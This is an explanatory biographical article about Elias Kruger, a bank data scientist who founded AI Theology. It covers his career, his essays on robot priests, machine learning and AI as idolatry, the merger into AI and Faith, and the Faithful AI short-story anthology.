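# Elias Kruger, data scientist, theology writer and founder of AI Theology

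## Who is Elias Kruger, and how did a bank's data scientist come to write theology?

Elias Kruger is a data scientist who writes about Christian theology. He founded AI Theology, a website, podcast and online community on Christian faith and artificial intelligence, and ran it while working for the US bank Wells Fargo. In 2023 AI Theology merged into AI and Faith, an interfaith organisation of technologists, scholars and religious leaders that brings religious ethics into debates on AI.

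Many people will now come across Kruger's name through AI and Faith's podcast. In *Faithful AI Book*, he and Brian Sigmon, a fellow advisor to the organisation, discussed an anthology of short stories that imagine religious life in 2045. In one story, by Chris Braniff, a man repairs AI-powered "Jesus kiosks". Kruger later hosted Braniff again in *Faithful AI*, an episode on how AI and virtual reality may change religious experience. People in finance are more likely to know him from Finovate, a series of financial technology conferences that had him on its programme twice in 2026.

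### A career in bank analytics

When AI and Faith first introduced Kruger to its readers, probably in the second half of 2019, it described him as a senior data scientist and vice president at Wells Fargo in Atlanta, with over 15 years of industry experience. In a later biography, also undated, it called him a quantitative analytics manager and vice president. "Vice president" is a common grade in American banks, well below the executives who run them. The change from scientist to manager suggests that Kruger had moved from building models to managing the people who build them.

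Quantitative analytics at a bank means using its records to make numerical predictions. For example, a bank may want to know which customers to write to about a new savings account. Its analysts take an earlier campaign, where they know who replied, and fit a model that estimates each customer's probability of replying from what the bank knew beforehand, such as balances or the age of the account. They then test the model on customers left out of the fitting. If about one in ten replied among those with a predicted chance of 10%, the model is well calibrated, and the bank can use it to decide whom to write to next time. Other teams build similar models for loan defaults and fraud, where mistakes cost more and the bank may have to explain to a regulator how a model reached its result.

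The fullest account of Kruger's own work at the bank is *Elias Kruger*, a speaker profile from Informa Connect, the events company behind Finovate, for the May 2026 Finovate conference in San Diego. He led teams that designed models for marketing and for personalisation, which means choosing what each customer sees. He also launched a programme that set graduates of master's courses in analytics to work on real problems. Informa Connect credits the programme with strengthening the bank's analytics in the United States and India. Conference profiles are promotional and speakers often supply the text, so the description of his duties is more reliable than the praise for the results.

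By the time of that conference Kruger had left Wells Fargo. Informa Connect called him a former data science leader at the bank who was starting a consulting practice for community banks, credit unions and fintechs (financial technology companies). For the September conference in New York, Informa Connect's *Elias Kruger* listed him as managing partner of Long-Range AI Consulting. His pitch there is that small lenders compete against banks with far more analysts, and that he can adapt large-bank methods to their size. In August 2026 AI and Faith's *Our Experts* still listed him at Wells Fargo, but biographies that describe him as an employee there are probably out of date.

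The figures for his experience don't show how long he worked at the bank. AI and Faith credited him with over 15 years in "industry" in the first notice. Informa Connect credited him with over 15 years of "leadership" in May 2026 and over 20 years of solving business problems that September. The last figure includes startups and consulting as well as Wells Fargo. If the first figure is accurate, he started working in 2004 or earlier, about 15 years before he joined AI and Faith.

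Kruger's two sets of biographies barely overlap, though AI and Faith's covers both his bank job and his theology. Informa Connect's conference profile leaves out religion, stating only that he has co-authored papers on ethical AI, edited a book and advised "a global non-profit", presumably AI and Faith. It also mentions that he recently studied generative AI at MIT and Emory University, but doesn't name a qualification.

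### Theology, and a blog

According to AI and Faith's later biography, Kruger has an MBA from Regent University and a "Masters of Theology" from Fuller Seminary. Fuller is an evangelical seminary in California that takes students from many denominations. Regent is a Christian university in Virginia, founded by the television evangelist Pat Robertson. Even Kruger's business training came from a religious institution, which makes his turn to theology seem less surprising than it might from his job titles alone.

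The exact name of the Fuller degree is uncertain because AI and Faith's wording could refer to either of two qualifications. North American seminaries usually reserve the title Master of Theology, or ThM, for an advanced degree that students take after a first degree in divinity. A Master of Arts in theology is more introductory, but people often call it a master's in theology too.

There are no published dates for Kruger's degrees or the launch of the AI Theology website, and no known account by him of why he started the site. It is therefore unclear whether he went to seminary and then looked for ways to use theology in his work, or went to seminary because of questions he met at work. The site was running by the time he joined AI and Faith, which described the site's aim as applying "a thoughtful Christian lens to the promise and peril of Artificial Intelligence".

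Kruger comes closest to explaining how he came to write theology in an essay on machine learning, which AI and Faith republished from the site. He mentions that a week earlier he had watched a Netflix documentary about AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading human player at the board game Go. The film came out in 2017, so he wrote the essay that year or later.

Most of it is a plain lesson in computing. In ordinary programming, Kruger explains, a person works out in advance what the machine should do in each situation and writes it down as instructions. His example is the "Publish" button on his own blog: he clicks it and the text appears on the web, because some programmer once thought through every step. In machine learning the person sets up the conditions for learning and the machine finds its own way. To get a computer to win at the Atari game Pong, one could play for hours, note down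 the winning strategies and code each of them, or one could let the computer play millions of games and keep improving its score. (Pong came to mind, he admits, because he was preparing a camp for middle schoolers.)

He turns to religion only in the last two paragraphs, where he uses the contrast as a metaphor and proposes that people might think of their relationship with God as an unequal partnership instead of blind obedience. "Who says technology has nothing to teach religion?" he asks near the start.

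The essay gives some evidence of how Kruger's data science and theology fit together. He begins with a technique from his own trade, explains it much as he might to a new colleague, and then asks what it could show about God. He even includes the data scientist in the argument, as the person who sets the terms on which the machine learns. He also covers both "promise and peril". Computers can learn patterns no human mind could, but AlphaGo's makers could not always tell why it chose a move, and Kruger worries that people who hand learning over to machines may end up "at the mercy of the algorithm". Someone who builds models for a bank has practical reasons to care about that problem, although Kruger doesn't mention banking in the essay. One essay can't establish why he began writing, but it does show that he thought computing should inform theology as well as the reverse.

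### Joining AI and Faith

AI and Faith started in the Seattle area. In 2018 it was little more than a website where a handful of writers posted book reviews, blog posts and news, according to its own review of its first two years. It aimed to give religious people who work in AI a direct voice in public debate, and to give theologians, ethicists and philosophers a sound factual basis for what they say about the technology. By the end of 2019 its local partners included Jewish, Muslim and Protestant congregations, as well as Seattle's three largest four-year colleges and universities.

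It has since found partners outside religion. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, admitted it as a member. It also runs a joint project with a security think tank on subjects including truth, accountability and the safety of fast-advancing systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* introduces the project as a way for faith communities to contribute to the future of AI.

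Kruger joined AI and Faith during its first expansion beyond the Pacific Northwest. In June 2019 Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, urged the organisation to go national, arguing that nobody else was doing this work across both the major faiths and the technical and humanities disciplines. The board agreed in July, and AI and Faith began inviting experts from around the country. The first group included Green, a retired chief of chaplains of the US Navy, and the principal author of an evangelical statement of principles on AI. By the end of the year, the organisation had grown from 25 experts to 54.

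AI and Faith announced Kruger along with four others: Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist at a health AI startup; Gilad Berenstein, who had founded a travel company; Matthew Dickerson, who teaches computer science at Middlebury College in Vermont; and Vikram Modgil, founder of a machine-learning startup. Kruger's entry was the only one to mention religion. The announcement is undated but was probably made between July and December 2019. Kruger in Atlanta and Dickerson in Vermont both lived far outside the organisation's home region, which suggests it came after the July decision, and the two-year review, written around the turn of the year, already lists Ahmad among the experts.

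All five were announced as "Founding Experts". AI and Faith was still giving newcomers that title in March 2020, so it referred to members of the expert community and is not evidence that Kruger helped to set up the organisation. AI and Faith now lists people in its directory as research fellows, contributing fellows or advisors. Kruger is an advisor, with computer science and theology as his fields. Advisors counsel the board and the fellows, provide content, speak at events and maintain ties with partner organisations.

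Kruger's mix of training is less unusual among the experts listed by AI and Faith than it would be in a bank. Phil Chen, who managed the launch of the first Android phone, has a divinity degree from Fuller. Bruce Baker, a former senior Microsoft executive, also studied at Fuller and is an ordained Presbyterian minister. Matthew Bell teaches computer science and works as a pastor. Kruger also had his own publication, AI Theology. The 2019 announcement mentioned it after his job at Wells Fargo, as a blog he "also" wrote, while the later biography describes him as its founder. When AI Theology and AI and Faith merged, AI and Faith described the merger as the outcome of years of partnership.

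## What does Kruger argue about AI and Christian faith?

Kruger argues for letting AI influence theology in a short, undated essay on robot priests that AI and Faith published. He was replying to an article by the journalist Sigal Samuel. Vox published that article on 9 September 2019, according to Robophilosophy's *Robot Priests can Perform your Funeral*, so Kruger wrote his reply that month or later.

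Samuel writes that theology shapes AI, and expects AI to change what believers think as well as how they worship. Kruger agrees, but where Samuel only predicts this influence, Kruger wants Christians to welcome it. Samuel's article opens with Mindar, a $1 million robot that preaches at a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. At the time, Mindar repeated a single sermon without using AI, but its makers planned to add machine learning so that it could respond to individual worshippers. Samuel also describes a German Protestant robot that gave preprogrammed blessings to more than 10,000 people, and SanTO, a 17-inch figure that answers a person's worries with a Bible verse.

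### The argument from intelligence

Kruger argues that AI is "nothing more than an extension of human intelligence". He thinks people who fear its influence mistakenly imagine technology as an independent force outside humanity. In his view, theologians who work in a world with AI are therefore still doing theology with intelligence. He sees no important difference between natural and artificial intelligence: "Whether it is neurons or silicon, the outcome is the same."

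Kruger bases this view on his belief that God created the world through intelligence. He distinguishes this belief from intelligent design, the movement that disputes evolutionary biology. He accepts evolution and sees God's action in its purpose and direction. He argues that people who extend intelligence beyond human bodies are therefore continuing creation, and that Christians should celebrate this.

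Kruger holds that AI reaches its full potential only when people direct it towards "the flourishing of all life on this earth". Developers who build AI for its own sake, or to maximise profits, miss that purpose, and he calls the result sinful, in the old sense of missing the mark. He argues that technical knowledge can't supply the purpose, so theology must inform the development of AI. He wants more "priest-technologists and pastor-scientists" to do this work.

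Kruger calls robot priests "a good start". He thinks they should augment human priests, by filling in when none is available or by adding to ceremonies that a human leads. He ends by quoting Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian at Villanova University whom Samuel interviewed. Delio describes the relation between people and robots as a partnership that could become "symbiotic". Kruger admits that AI, like any human development, is "never free from malice", but he doesn't discuss any particular danger.

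Kruger's argument depends mostly on his claim about flourishing. Human intelligence also produces weapons and fraud, so we have no reason to welcome AI just because it extends that intelligence. The claim that God creates through intelligence adds little, for the same reason. By Kruger's own standard, we should welcome a system if it serves flourishing, but he says little about how to tell whether it does. He doesn't say where earning a profit turns into maximising it, which is a practical question for anyone who builds marketing models at a bank. He also moves within a paragraph from the flourishing of all life to "human flourishing", and the two can conflict. Michael DeLashmutt (2025), in *Theology After Intelligence*, a talk on AI and ministry, points out that every chatbot relies on a server farm that burns coal and consumes water.

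DeLashmutt shares Kruger's belief that making things is part of the human calling. In Exodus, God's Spirit fills the craftsman Bezalel so that he can design the tabernacle. But Genesis has the tower of Babel, and DeLashmutt concludes that technology is ambiguous and carries its makers' sins and biases. Kruger could accept all of this, but it would make his second step more modest, since building AI would then continue human failings along with God's creation.

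### Extension or partner?

"Extension" and "symbiosis" are hard to reconcile, because a symbiosis needs two parties. If AI is only human intelligence in another material, there is just one party, and people are partners with a robot only as a carpenter is partners with a saw. If the robot is a second party, its influence on theology comes at least partly from outside, and there is again reason for the fear that Kruger set out to calm.

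Kruger could reply that an extension can gain some independence. A company consists of people and their agreements, yet it can push its employees in a direction that none of them would have chosen. AI could naturally be seen the same way, which fits Kruger's remark about AlphaGo's unexplained moves. But he would have to give up the words "nothing more than", which are the most reassuring part of his claim.

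The theologian Marius Dorobantu makes a stronger argument for Kruger's conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as a Testing Ground for Key Theological Questions* (2022), though he isn't responding to Kruger. Dorobantu thinks theology tends to improve when something challenges it. Genesis says God made humans in God's image, and for centuries theologians took this to mean that only humans have intellect. Darwin made it much harder to separate humans from animals on that ground. Theologians responded with subtler accounts, for example that the image lies in human relationships or in the role humans play in the world.

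Dorobantu argues that theologians now have more accounts of how humans resemble God than they can choose between, each with good biblical support. Comparing humans with animals doesn't help them choose, because humans still look distinctive on almost any measure. AI might help, since it may come to match the abilities that animals lack. If a machine can reason and use language, theologians have to ask whether those abilities were ever what made humans resemble God. This argument needs only something new to compare humans with, so it doesn't depend on AI being an extension of humanity.

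Dorobantu also raises a difficulty that Kruger doesn't address. Biblical scholars already use algorithms to distinguish a text's authors. When a program gives a surprising answer and no explanation, scholars can take it on trust without knowing why it is right, or they can adjust the program until it gives the answer they expected and learn nothing. Doing theology with silicon therefore differs in at least one respect from doing it with neurons, because a human colleague can usually give reasons.

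### Can a robot do a priest's work?

Kruger's line about neurons and silicon is about intelligence, not priesthood. It implies that a robot can do a priest's work only if that work consists of intelligent output, such as the right words or good advice, and Kruger never says it does. But he also doesn't explain why robots should only augment priests if the outcome is the same.

Whether the right output is enough depends partly on the religion. Samuel explains that some Buddhists believe spinning a prayer wheel works even if nobody recites the words inside it, while Judaism puts great weight on the worshipper's intention. Mind Matters (2019) quotes Sister Mary Christa Nutt, who told Catholic News Agency that a Catholic priest acts in the person of Christ and needs an intellect and a will to cooperate with God's grace. She thinks a robot can't have either.

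Nutt's objection applies more to Delio than to Kruger. Delio asked whether ordination really changes a priest's being, as Catholic teaching holds, and suggested that priestliness might be programmed. *An Embodied vs a Silicon based Priesthood* briefly rebuts that idea, drawing on the Second Vatican Council's decree on priests. Most Protestants don't hold the Catholic doctrine of ordination, and Delio joked that a robot would probably do better as a Protestant. Kruger, who studied at an evangelical seminary, neither relies on the Catholic doctrine nor disputes it.

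Objections based on presence apply to more churches. DeLashmutt argues that preaching is more than "content", which AI will produce faster, and that pastoral care is more than therapy, which AI companions will provide more consistently. Care means sitting at a bedside and sharing silence. A preacher who leaves the sermon to a language model misses the chance to wrestle with God in prayer and study, which would be a loss even if the sermon were excellent. This directly challenges the claim that "the outcome is the same", because part of the work's value lies in what it does to the person doing it. The Prindle Institute makes a related point about listeners, arguing that priests can bring hope to people who fear death partly because priests too will die.

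In Upper House's *AI x Faith*, a recorded lecture from March 2026, the theologian and computer scientist Noreen Herzfeld sets a more exact test, using four conditions for an authentic relationship from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth. Each person must look the other in the eye, speak to and hear the other, help the other, and do so gladly. A chatbot can hold a conversation and can help with words, but not with physical tasks such as bringing someone chicken soup. Herzfeld thinks it fails completely on gladness, which requires freedom and emotion. An AI system has to respond as its makers designed it to, and she argues that it can't feel emotion because it has no body.

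Herzfeld's argument depends on a theory of emotion in which a bodily change is one stage of any real feeling, and there are other theories. Human clergy also don't always help gladly. A tired minister may conduct a funeral without much feeling, and the family may still be grateful for it. Herzfeld could answer that the minister is at least capable of caring.

Neither DeLashmutt nor Herzfeld is replying to Kruger, and he has a fair defence against both. He never proposed sending a robot when a priest could come. DeLashmutt expects people to turn to chatbots for pastoral care at three in the morning, when few ministers are awake. A machine that reads a psalm to someone who would otherwise be alone does not replace a human visitor.

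It's less clear that AI used for augmentation would stay limited to it. Herzfeld tells the story of "Father Justin", a virtual character that the organisation Catholic Answers designed to answer questions about Catholicism. It wore a clerical collar, and people soon began confessing their sins to it, although it could not give absolution or promise to keep a secret. After the Church objected, she says, the character became plain Justin, and people liked it less because they had wanted a priest.

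Money could have a similar effect. Samuel reports that in Japan, people who can't afford a human priest for a funeral can hire a robot named Pepper for much less. Kruger would let robots serve when humans "are not available", but a priest may be unavailable because the family is poor. Samuel worries that human contact is becoming a luxury good. If only the rich can hire priests, robots will have replaced them for the people who most need help, even if every temple still employs a priest. Kruger's test of flourishing would count against such an arrangement, but he doesn't consider this case.

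### God as a partner

Kruger's AI and Faith essay on machine learning dates from 2017 or later and is probably the older of the two, because he calls AlphaGo's victory "recent". In it, he uses the contrast between programming and machine learning as a metaphor for two ways to relate to God, rather than asking what machines should do in church.

Kruger connects AI to Christian faith through a remark by the pastor Christopher Benek, "We are God's AI," which implies that God relates to humans as a programmer relates to a machine. Kruger thinks Christians have for centuries pictured God as an absolute monarch who demands unquestioning obedience, much as a conventional program obeys its code. He objects to this picture mainly because of how religious leaders have used it. Believers who can't clearly separate God from the leader who speaks for God come to obey the leader as they would obey God,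 which lets the leader abuse them.

Kruger suggests instead an unequal partnership between "two intelligent beings who have separate wills". Humanity has its own share of the responsibility, and he wonders whether God is waiting for people to take it up. He phrases most of this as questions. His argument about abusive leaders would hold without any mention of computers, so AI illustrates it but isn't evidence for it. He could have supported the idea of an unequal partnership from the Bible, which often describes God's relation to Israel as a covenant, a bond between two very unequal parties.

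The illustration is weak because a data scientist who trains a program to play Pong lets it find its own strategy but still decides that it should try to win. Machine learning therefore illustrates freedom over means well, but separate wills would also require some freedom over ends. Herzfeld's Upper House lecture includes a useful caution that humans may image God in one way and AI may image humans in another, and that both images are partial.

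The two essays also conflict if taken literally. If AI is nothing more than an extension of its makers' intelligence, as Kruger writes about robot priests, and humans are God's AI, then humans are nothing more than an extension of God's intelligence and have no separate will. Kruger was writing short pieces for a general audience and may never have meant to combine them. Still, he would have to choose between them, because the idea of partnership depends on a creation that can become something other than its creator, and he reassures readers about robot priests by denying that AI can do this.

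### Idolatry and AI risk

By 2023 Kruger had become more wary of generative AI, describing it in *Consulting an Oracle*, an essay for AI and Faith, as "an intelligent partner" that had once been "an obedient slave". The essay is undated, but he writes that ChatGPT appeared "last November", and a reader commented in December 2023. The essay is about idolatry, which he defines as attributing ultimate value where it doesn't belong. By this definition, anything people wrongly put their trust in is an idol, even if they don't bow to it.

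Kruger doubts that many people trust AI to solve all their problems. He cites a Pew report in which 85% of Americans were concerned or ambivalent about its impact on society. He worries more that people will become dependent on it. A search engine returns a list of links, while a chatbot replies like a person, and its fluency can make even an absurd idea sound true. People who are too lazy to check the answers may let an unreliable model do their thinking. Others may replace friends or lovers with companion chatbots that companies have designed to extract money and information from them. He also expects that some people will build religions around AI.

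Kruger and Herzfeld largely agree about AI companions. She adds that companies competing for users make these chatbots agreeable, which is bad for people because an agreeable companion never forces them to grow.

Kruger then warns his religious readers that those who rush to defend the uniqueness of humanity against machines may be guilty of an "idolatry of tradition", because they care more about protecting a belief than about facing new evidence. This is a fair warning about motives, but it can't show that the belief is false, and Kruger himself says that accuracy isn't the issue. DeLashmutt and Herzfeld give reasons for thinking that a machine can't minister as a person does, and someone who disagrees has to answer those reasons.

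Kruger comes closest to discussing catastrophic risk in the same essay, where he briefly mentions the destruction that AI could cause in the wrong hands. He also notes the debate over whether creative AI shows glimpses of self-awareness, but thinks that dwelling on it "misses the point". In his essays on robot priests, machine learning and idolatry, he doesn't discuss alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) or the chance that a system could cause a disaster without anyone misusing it. The description of the AI Theology podcast lists AI ethics and "AI for good" among its topics but doesn't mention safety.

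AI and Faith has since become more closely connected to these questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supports the project that AI and Faith launched with the Institute for Security and Technology in October 2025. This support is not evidence of Kruger's own opinions.

Kruger is concerned with the purpose for which people build AI. A good purpose doesn't solve the alignment problem, since a system may do things that its well-meaning builders never wanted. In *Playing God*, Micah Redding addresses that problem from a Christian standpoint. Many people who work on AI safety accept the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that a system of any intelligence could pursue almost any goal. Redding argues that classical Christianity rejects this thesis, because true intelligence naturally aligns with goodness. He would therefore align AI by bringing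 it into relationships of reason and trust rather than by hard-coding particular values.

Kruger's position could support either answer to whether intelligence needs goodness to be complete. He says intelligence falls short of its potential until someone directs it towards flourishing. This could mean that intelligence without goodness is incomplete, as Redding believes. But he also warns against companies that use AI to maximise profit, and this warning would have little point unless AI could serve a bad goal well.

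## What did AI Theology become, and what does Kruger do now?

Kruger interviewed Redding for AI Theology's podcast, probably in 2022. By then the project had grown well beyond the blog Kruger was writing when he joined AI and Faith. In 2023 it had the podcast, a Facebook community of about 1,000 people and a book of short stories under way. That autumn it became part of AI and Faith.

### The podcast

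AI Theology released nine podcast episodes in 2022 and 2023, for listeners who had trouble finding good material on faith and new technology. In the third, *AI Theology Podcast, Episode 3, Demystifying Christian Transhumanism*, Kruger asked Redding where Christian transhumanism came from, where it was going and how it shaped Redding's practice as a Christian. The episode's listing has no date, but it most likely came out in 2022, since the podcast started that year and this was an early episode.

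Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as disease and ageing. Christian transhumanists believe that such advances further God's plan, according to AI and Faith's *A Deep Dive into Transhumanism and the Christian Perspective*. Redding founded the Christian Transhumanist Association.

Many Christians would object that they look to God for victory over death, and that a movement looking to medicine for it is a rival religion. Redding gives part of an answer in Beatrice Institute's *Can Christians Embrace Transhumanism on Their Own Terms?* He thinks people should ask what a technology does to relationships and communities instead of how far is too far, and he sees no limit to the pursuit of something truly good. This approach works well for a hearing implant, which lets someone join in a conversation again. It is less helpful for judging greatly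 extended lifespans, because people disagree about whether families and communities would be better off with them.

Redding was a natural guest for Kruger. Kruger's idea that building AI continues God's creation is close to what Christian transhumanists believe about technology in general, and he and Redding both want religious people to influence the ethics of new technology. But interviewing Redding doesn't mean Kruger endorses transhumanism, and his essays on robot priests, machine learning and idolatry don't argue for it.

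### The merger with AI and Faith

The leaders of AI Theology and AI and Faith began discussing a merger in early June 2023. They compared their groups' work, found many overlaps, including Kruger himself, who ran AI Theology and advised AI and Faith, and decided they should combine. AI and Faith didn't give a year in its announcement, but in a later account of the anthology it dated the merger to the fall of 2023.

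AI Theology was "folding completely under the larger AI and Faith infrastructure". It brought its content, a web portal, some additional experts and the Facebook community. In return, Kruger joined AI and Faith's executive team.

AI and Faith expected the merger to help it reach more people, probably mainly because of AI Theology's Facebook community. AI and Faith had grown by inviting experts, and by August 2026 it listed 223 of them. AI Theology had fewer specialists but had built an audience. It is uncertain how much that audience helped AI and Faith reach more people, because Facebook membership figures include people who have stopped reading.

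The two groups also agreed to share volunteers. One small example is Isabelle Braconnot, whose name appears in the Spotify address for Kruger's interview with Redding and who later edited AI and Faith's podcast. AI Theology's podcast ended in the year of the merger. Redding was also the guest on the 57th episode of AI and Faith's podcast, hosted by Gilad Berenstein, who had joined AI and Faith in the same group as Kruger.

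Kruger's new post put him on AI and Faith's executive leadership team. In a year-end review, the organisation thanked the team's four members, Kruger, Mark Graves, Thomas Osborn and David Brenner. Osborn co-founded AI and Faith, Brenner now chairs its board and Graves directs its research. Below them, more than two dozen volunteers led or worked in four teams, which covered editorial work, programmes, the expert network, and media and technology.

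The review is undated but almost certainly covers 2023. In it, AI and Faith mentions that its experts answered a White House request for information on AI policy in July and that five of them featured in *Christianity Today*'s October cover story, both of which fit that year.

### How *Faithful AI* came together

The merger happened partway through work on *Faithful AI*. AI and Faith describes the anthology as a project of nearly two years, modelled on *AI 2041* by the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan. Chen's stories imagine life with AI in 2041, and Lee explains the technology after each one. *Faithful AI* was meant to be a version about faith, set in 2045.

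They began with scenario planning, a method that the oil company Shell popularized in the 1970s. Planners choose a few important things they can't predict, combine the possible outcomes, and describe the world that would follow from each combination, rather than trying to forecast the future. A plan that makes sense in only one of those worlds is risky.

For *Faithful AI*, the planners first studied large trends in several fields and then chose two variables, how well humanity deals with climate change and how well countries cooperate. Each could go well or badly, which gave four versions of 2045. They range from one in which countries cooperate and have climate change under control to one in which they have failed at both. In one mixed version, rival powers might each switch to clean energy for their own security while barely cooperating. In the other, friendly governments might have to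 work together to manage the droughts and migration they had failed to prevent.

The planners then asked what AI and religion would look like in each world. They wondered how a general war would change the use of AI, how churches would respond to a society that was quickly becoming sustainable, and how poor people would use the technology. They described all four worlds in detail. Although an interfaith organisation published the book, they paid particular attention to global Christianity, which they thought might serve as a template for other religions. That is doubtful, because a religion without clergy or congregations of the Christian kind could be affected quite differently.

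The method suits fiction about technology because the scenarios made contributors think about the society first. Writers who start from a gadget tend to leave the rest of the world as it is today. But the pace of AI progress wasn't one of the two variables, even though it is at least as hard to predict as the climate or diplomacy. The scenarios therefore helped writers explore how war would affect AI more than how a sudden advance in AI would affect war. The choice of variables fits Kruger's essays, which treat AI's effects as depending mostly on what people want from it.

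In early 2023 the planners opened a writing contest, and writers sent in stories that followed the scenarios, on subjects including parenthood, free will, mental health and medical care by robots. After the merger the editors commissioned essays responding to the stories, and AI and Faith's network made it easier to find writers. Brian Green, the technology ethicist who had urged AI and Faith to go national, responded to Julian Dreiman's story about an indigenous man looking for community in a Chile saturated with AI. Green's essay is about how technology changes human relationships.

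AI and Faith's page for the book gives two figures for the number of stories. It describes eight visions of the future, each with a short expert essay, but it also reprints the description of an early podcast episode, which gives the number as ten. Eight is almost certainly right, since eight stories and eight essays account for the sixteen writers who took part. The podcast description still calls the anthology a "new book project", so the plan may have been for ten stories at that stage. The number ten could also have come from Lee's book, whose subtitle is *Ten Visions for Our Future*.

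The book came out by the summer of 2024. AI and Faith called it "recently published" in a podcast description dated 29 August 2024. It was already on Amazon when Kruger and Brian Sigmon discussed it in episode 14 of the podcast. That episode came out in about July, judging by the dates of later episodes, such as episode 19 on 20 September. If the work took nearly two years, it began in the second half of 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT.

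Kruger's exact role in the book is less certain. AI and Faith uses "we" when describing the project and doesn't name an editor. Informa Connect credits Kruger with an edited book, presumably *Faithful AI*. The contest opened months before the merger, when the project must have belonged to AI Theology. It is therefore reasonable to call Kruger an editor of the anthology and probably the person who started it, though others may have shared both roles.

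### "Repair Man" and the other stories

Chris Braniff's "Repair Man" shows how a story of this kind can raise a religious question. Its main character repairs "Jesus kiosks," where people can meet a computer-generated Jesus, with realistic sights, sounds and even smells. He discovers that virtual reality can be much more than entertainment.

Braniff's repairman is a better choice than a worshipper or an inventor, because he knows that parts produce the voice and the smell, and that the parts break. If he still finds something real in the experience, he has to ask whether knowing how a machine produces an encounter with Jesus makes the encounter false.

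There is a fair case that it doesn't. Churches have used incense, music and coloured glass for centuries to help people pray, and nobody thinks a prayer fails because an organ builder can explain the sound. Unlike these, a kiosk that speaks as Jesus can answer a worshipper and tell him to forgive a brother or give money away, so somebody has to decide what it will say. If a technology company decides, the company speaks to believers with an authority no pastor would claim. The virtual "Father Justin" caused trouble by wearing a priest's collar, and speaking as Jesus goes much further.

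Kruger discussed these problems when he hosted Braniff and Shanen Boettcher, who wrote the essay on the story. AI and Faith lists authority, digital spirituality and the limits of "big tech religion" among the subjects they covered. Boettcher's doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews was on AI's role in how people acquire religious knowledge.

The episode's title also calls the kiosks "digital relics", a comparison that is only partly convincing. A relic, such as a saint's bone or clothing, matters to believers because of its connection with the saint. A kiosk has no such connection with Jesus, and factories can make any number of them. But someone who believed they had met God in a particular kiosk might treasure it as people treasure a shrine.

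A pastor who objected to a kiosk would have a much harder time in a world at war, where it might be the only place of worship still open. In the most hopeful of the four scenarios, it might be one more thing to try on a Saturday afternoon.

Two of the other stories are close to subjects Kruger had written about. One is "Project Grace", by Peter Rothe, in which a burned-out pastor helps an AI system through an existential crisis. The system is close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The story reverses the usual question about robot priests by having a human give pastoral care to a machine. It also takes seriously the possibility of a self-aware machine, which Kruger had treated as a distraction in his essay on idolatry. David Kim, who runs an organisation concerned with faith and work, discussed the story with Rothe on the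 podcast.

Whitney Whitener's "Nanny" is closer to Kruger's worry about dependence on AI. A single mother relies on a voice assistant to help with her newborn. It gives her practical support and company, but it also makes her uneasy. Advice to depend on it less may not help someone alone with a baby at night, so her case is harder than that of the lazy chatbot users Kruger criticises.

AI and Faith hopes that the anthology will help religious people "bend AI's development towards human flourishing". The text is unsigned, but the wording is close to Kruger's, as is the hope that technology will become a partner as well as a tool. It also calls the book a "blueprint", which is too strong a word for stories that their makers say are not predictions. Fiction can show a congregation why it might want or fear a Jesus kiosk, but it can't show an engineer what to build instead. There is no evidence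 so far that the book has influenced anyone who develops AI.

### Kruger's public roles since the merger

After the merger, Kruger did much of his public work on AI and Faith's podcast. It released eight episodes between 15 August and 21 November 2024, and he helped produce the last six. He hosted two of them, the conversation about "Repair Man" on 20 September and one with Whitener and Sigmon about "Nanny" on 21 November. Four of the eight episodes were about the anthology. Others he helped produce included a town hall on AI in the church and an interview with Rabbi Daniel Weiner about whether AI could help religions reach younger people.

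He also spoke on a panel about AI and work, which AI and Faith recorded in June 2024 and released that September. Daniel Heck hosted it, and the other speakers were Graves, the university librarian Michael Paulus and Quintin McGrath, who had spent 24 years at the consulting firm Deloitte. Kruger and McGrath both knew the subject from working at large companies. The panel discussed how AI will change jobs and how faith could help people use it ethically at work.

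Kruger's only dated public talks from 2025 and 2026 appear to be at the two Finovate conferences, on 5–7 May and 9–11 September 2026. Informa Connect presented him there as a consultant. He may well have given talks in churches or seminaries that nobody announced online.

It is unclear whether Kruger still helps run AI and Faith. The August 2026 directory lists him as an Advisor and doesn't mention the executive team. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister and lecturer in religion, is now the organization's executive director. He joined in August 2025, according to AI and Faith's *Greg Cootsona, PhD*.

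That doesn't mean he has left the team. He was already an Advisor when he joined it in 2023, and the directory puts leaders in the same categories as everyone else. Cootsona is listed as a Contributing Fellow and Brenner, the board chair, as an Advisor. Their entries also mention their leadership posts, while Kruger's mentions only Wells Fargo and the founding of "AI and Theology". But his entry is out of date, since it still places him at the bank, and it may never have mentioned the executive post.
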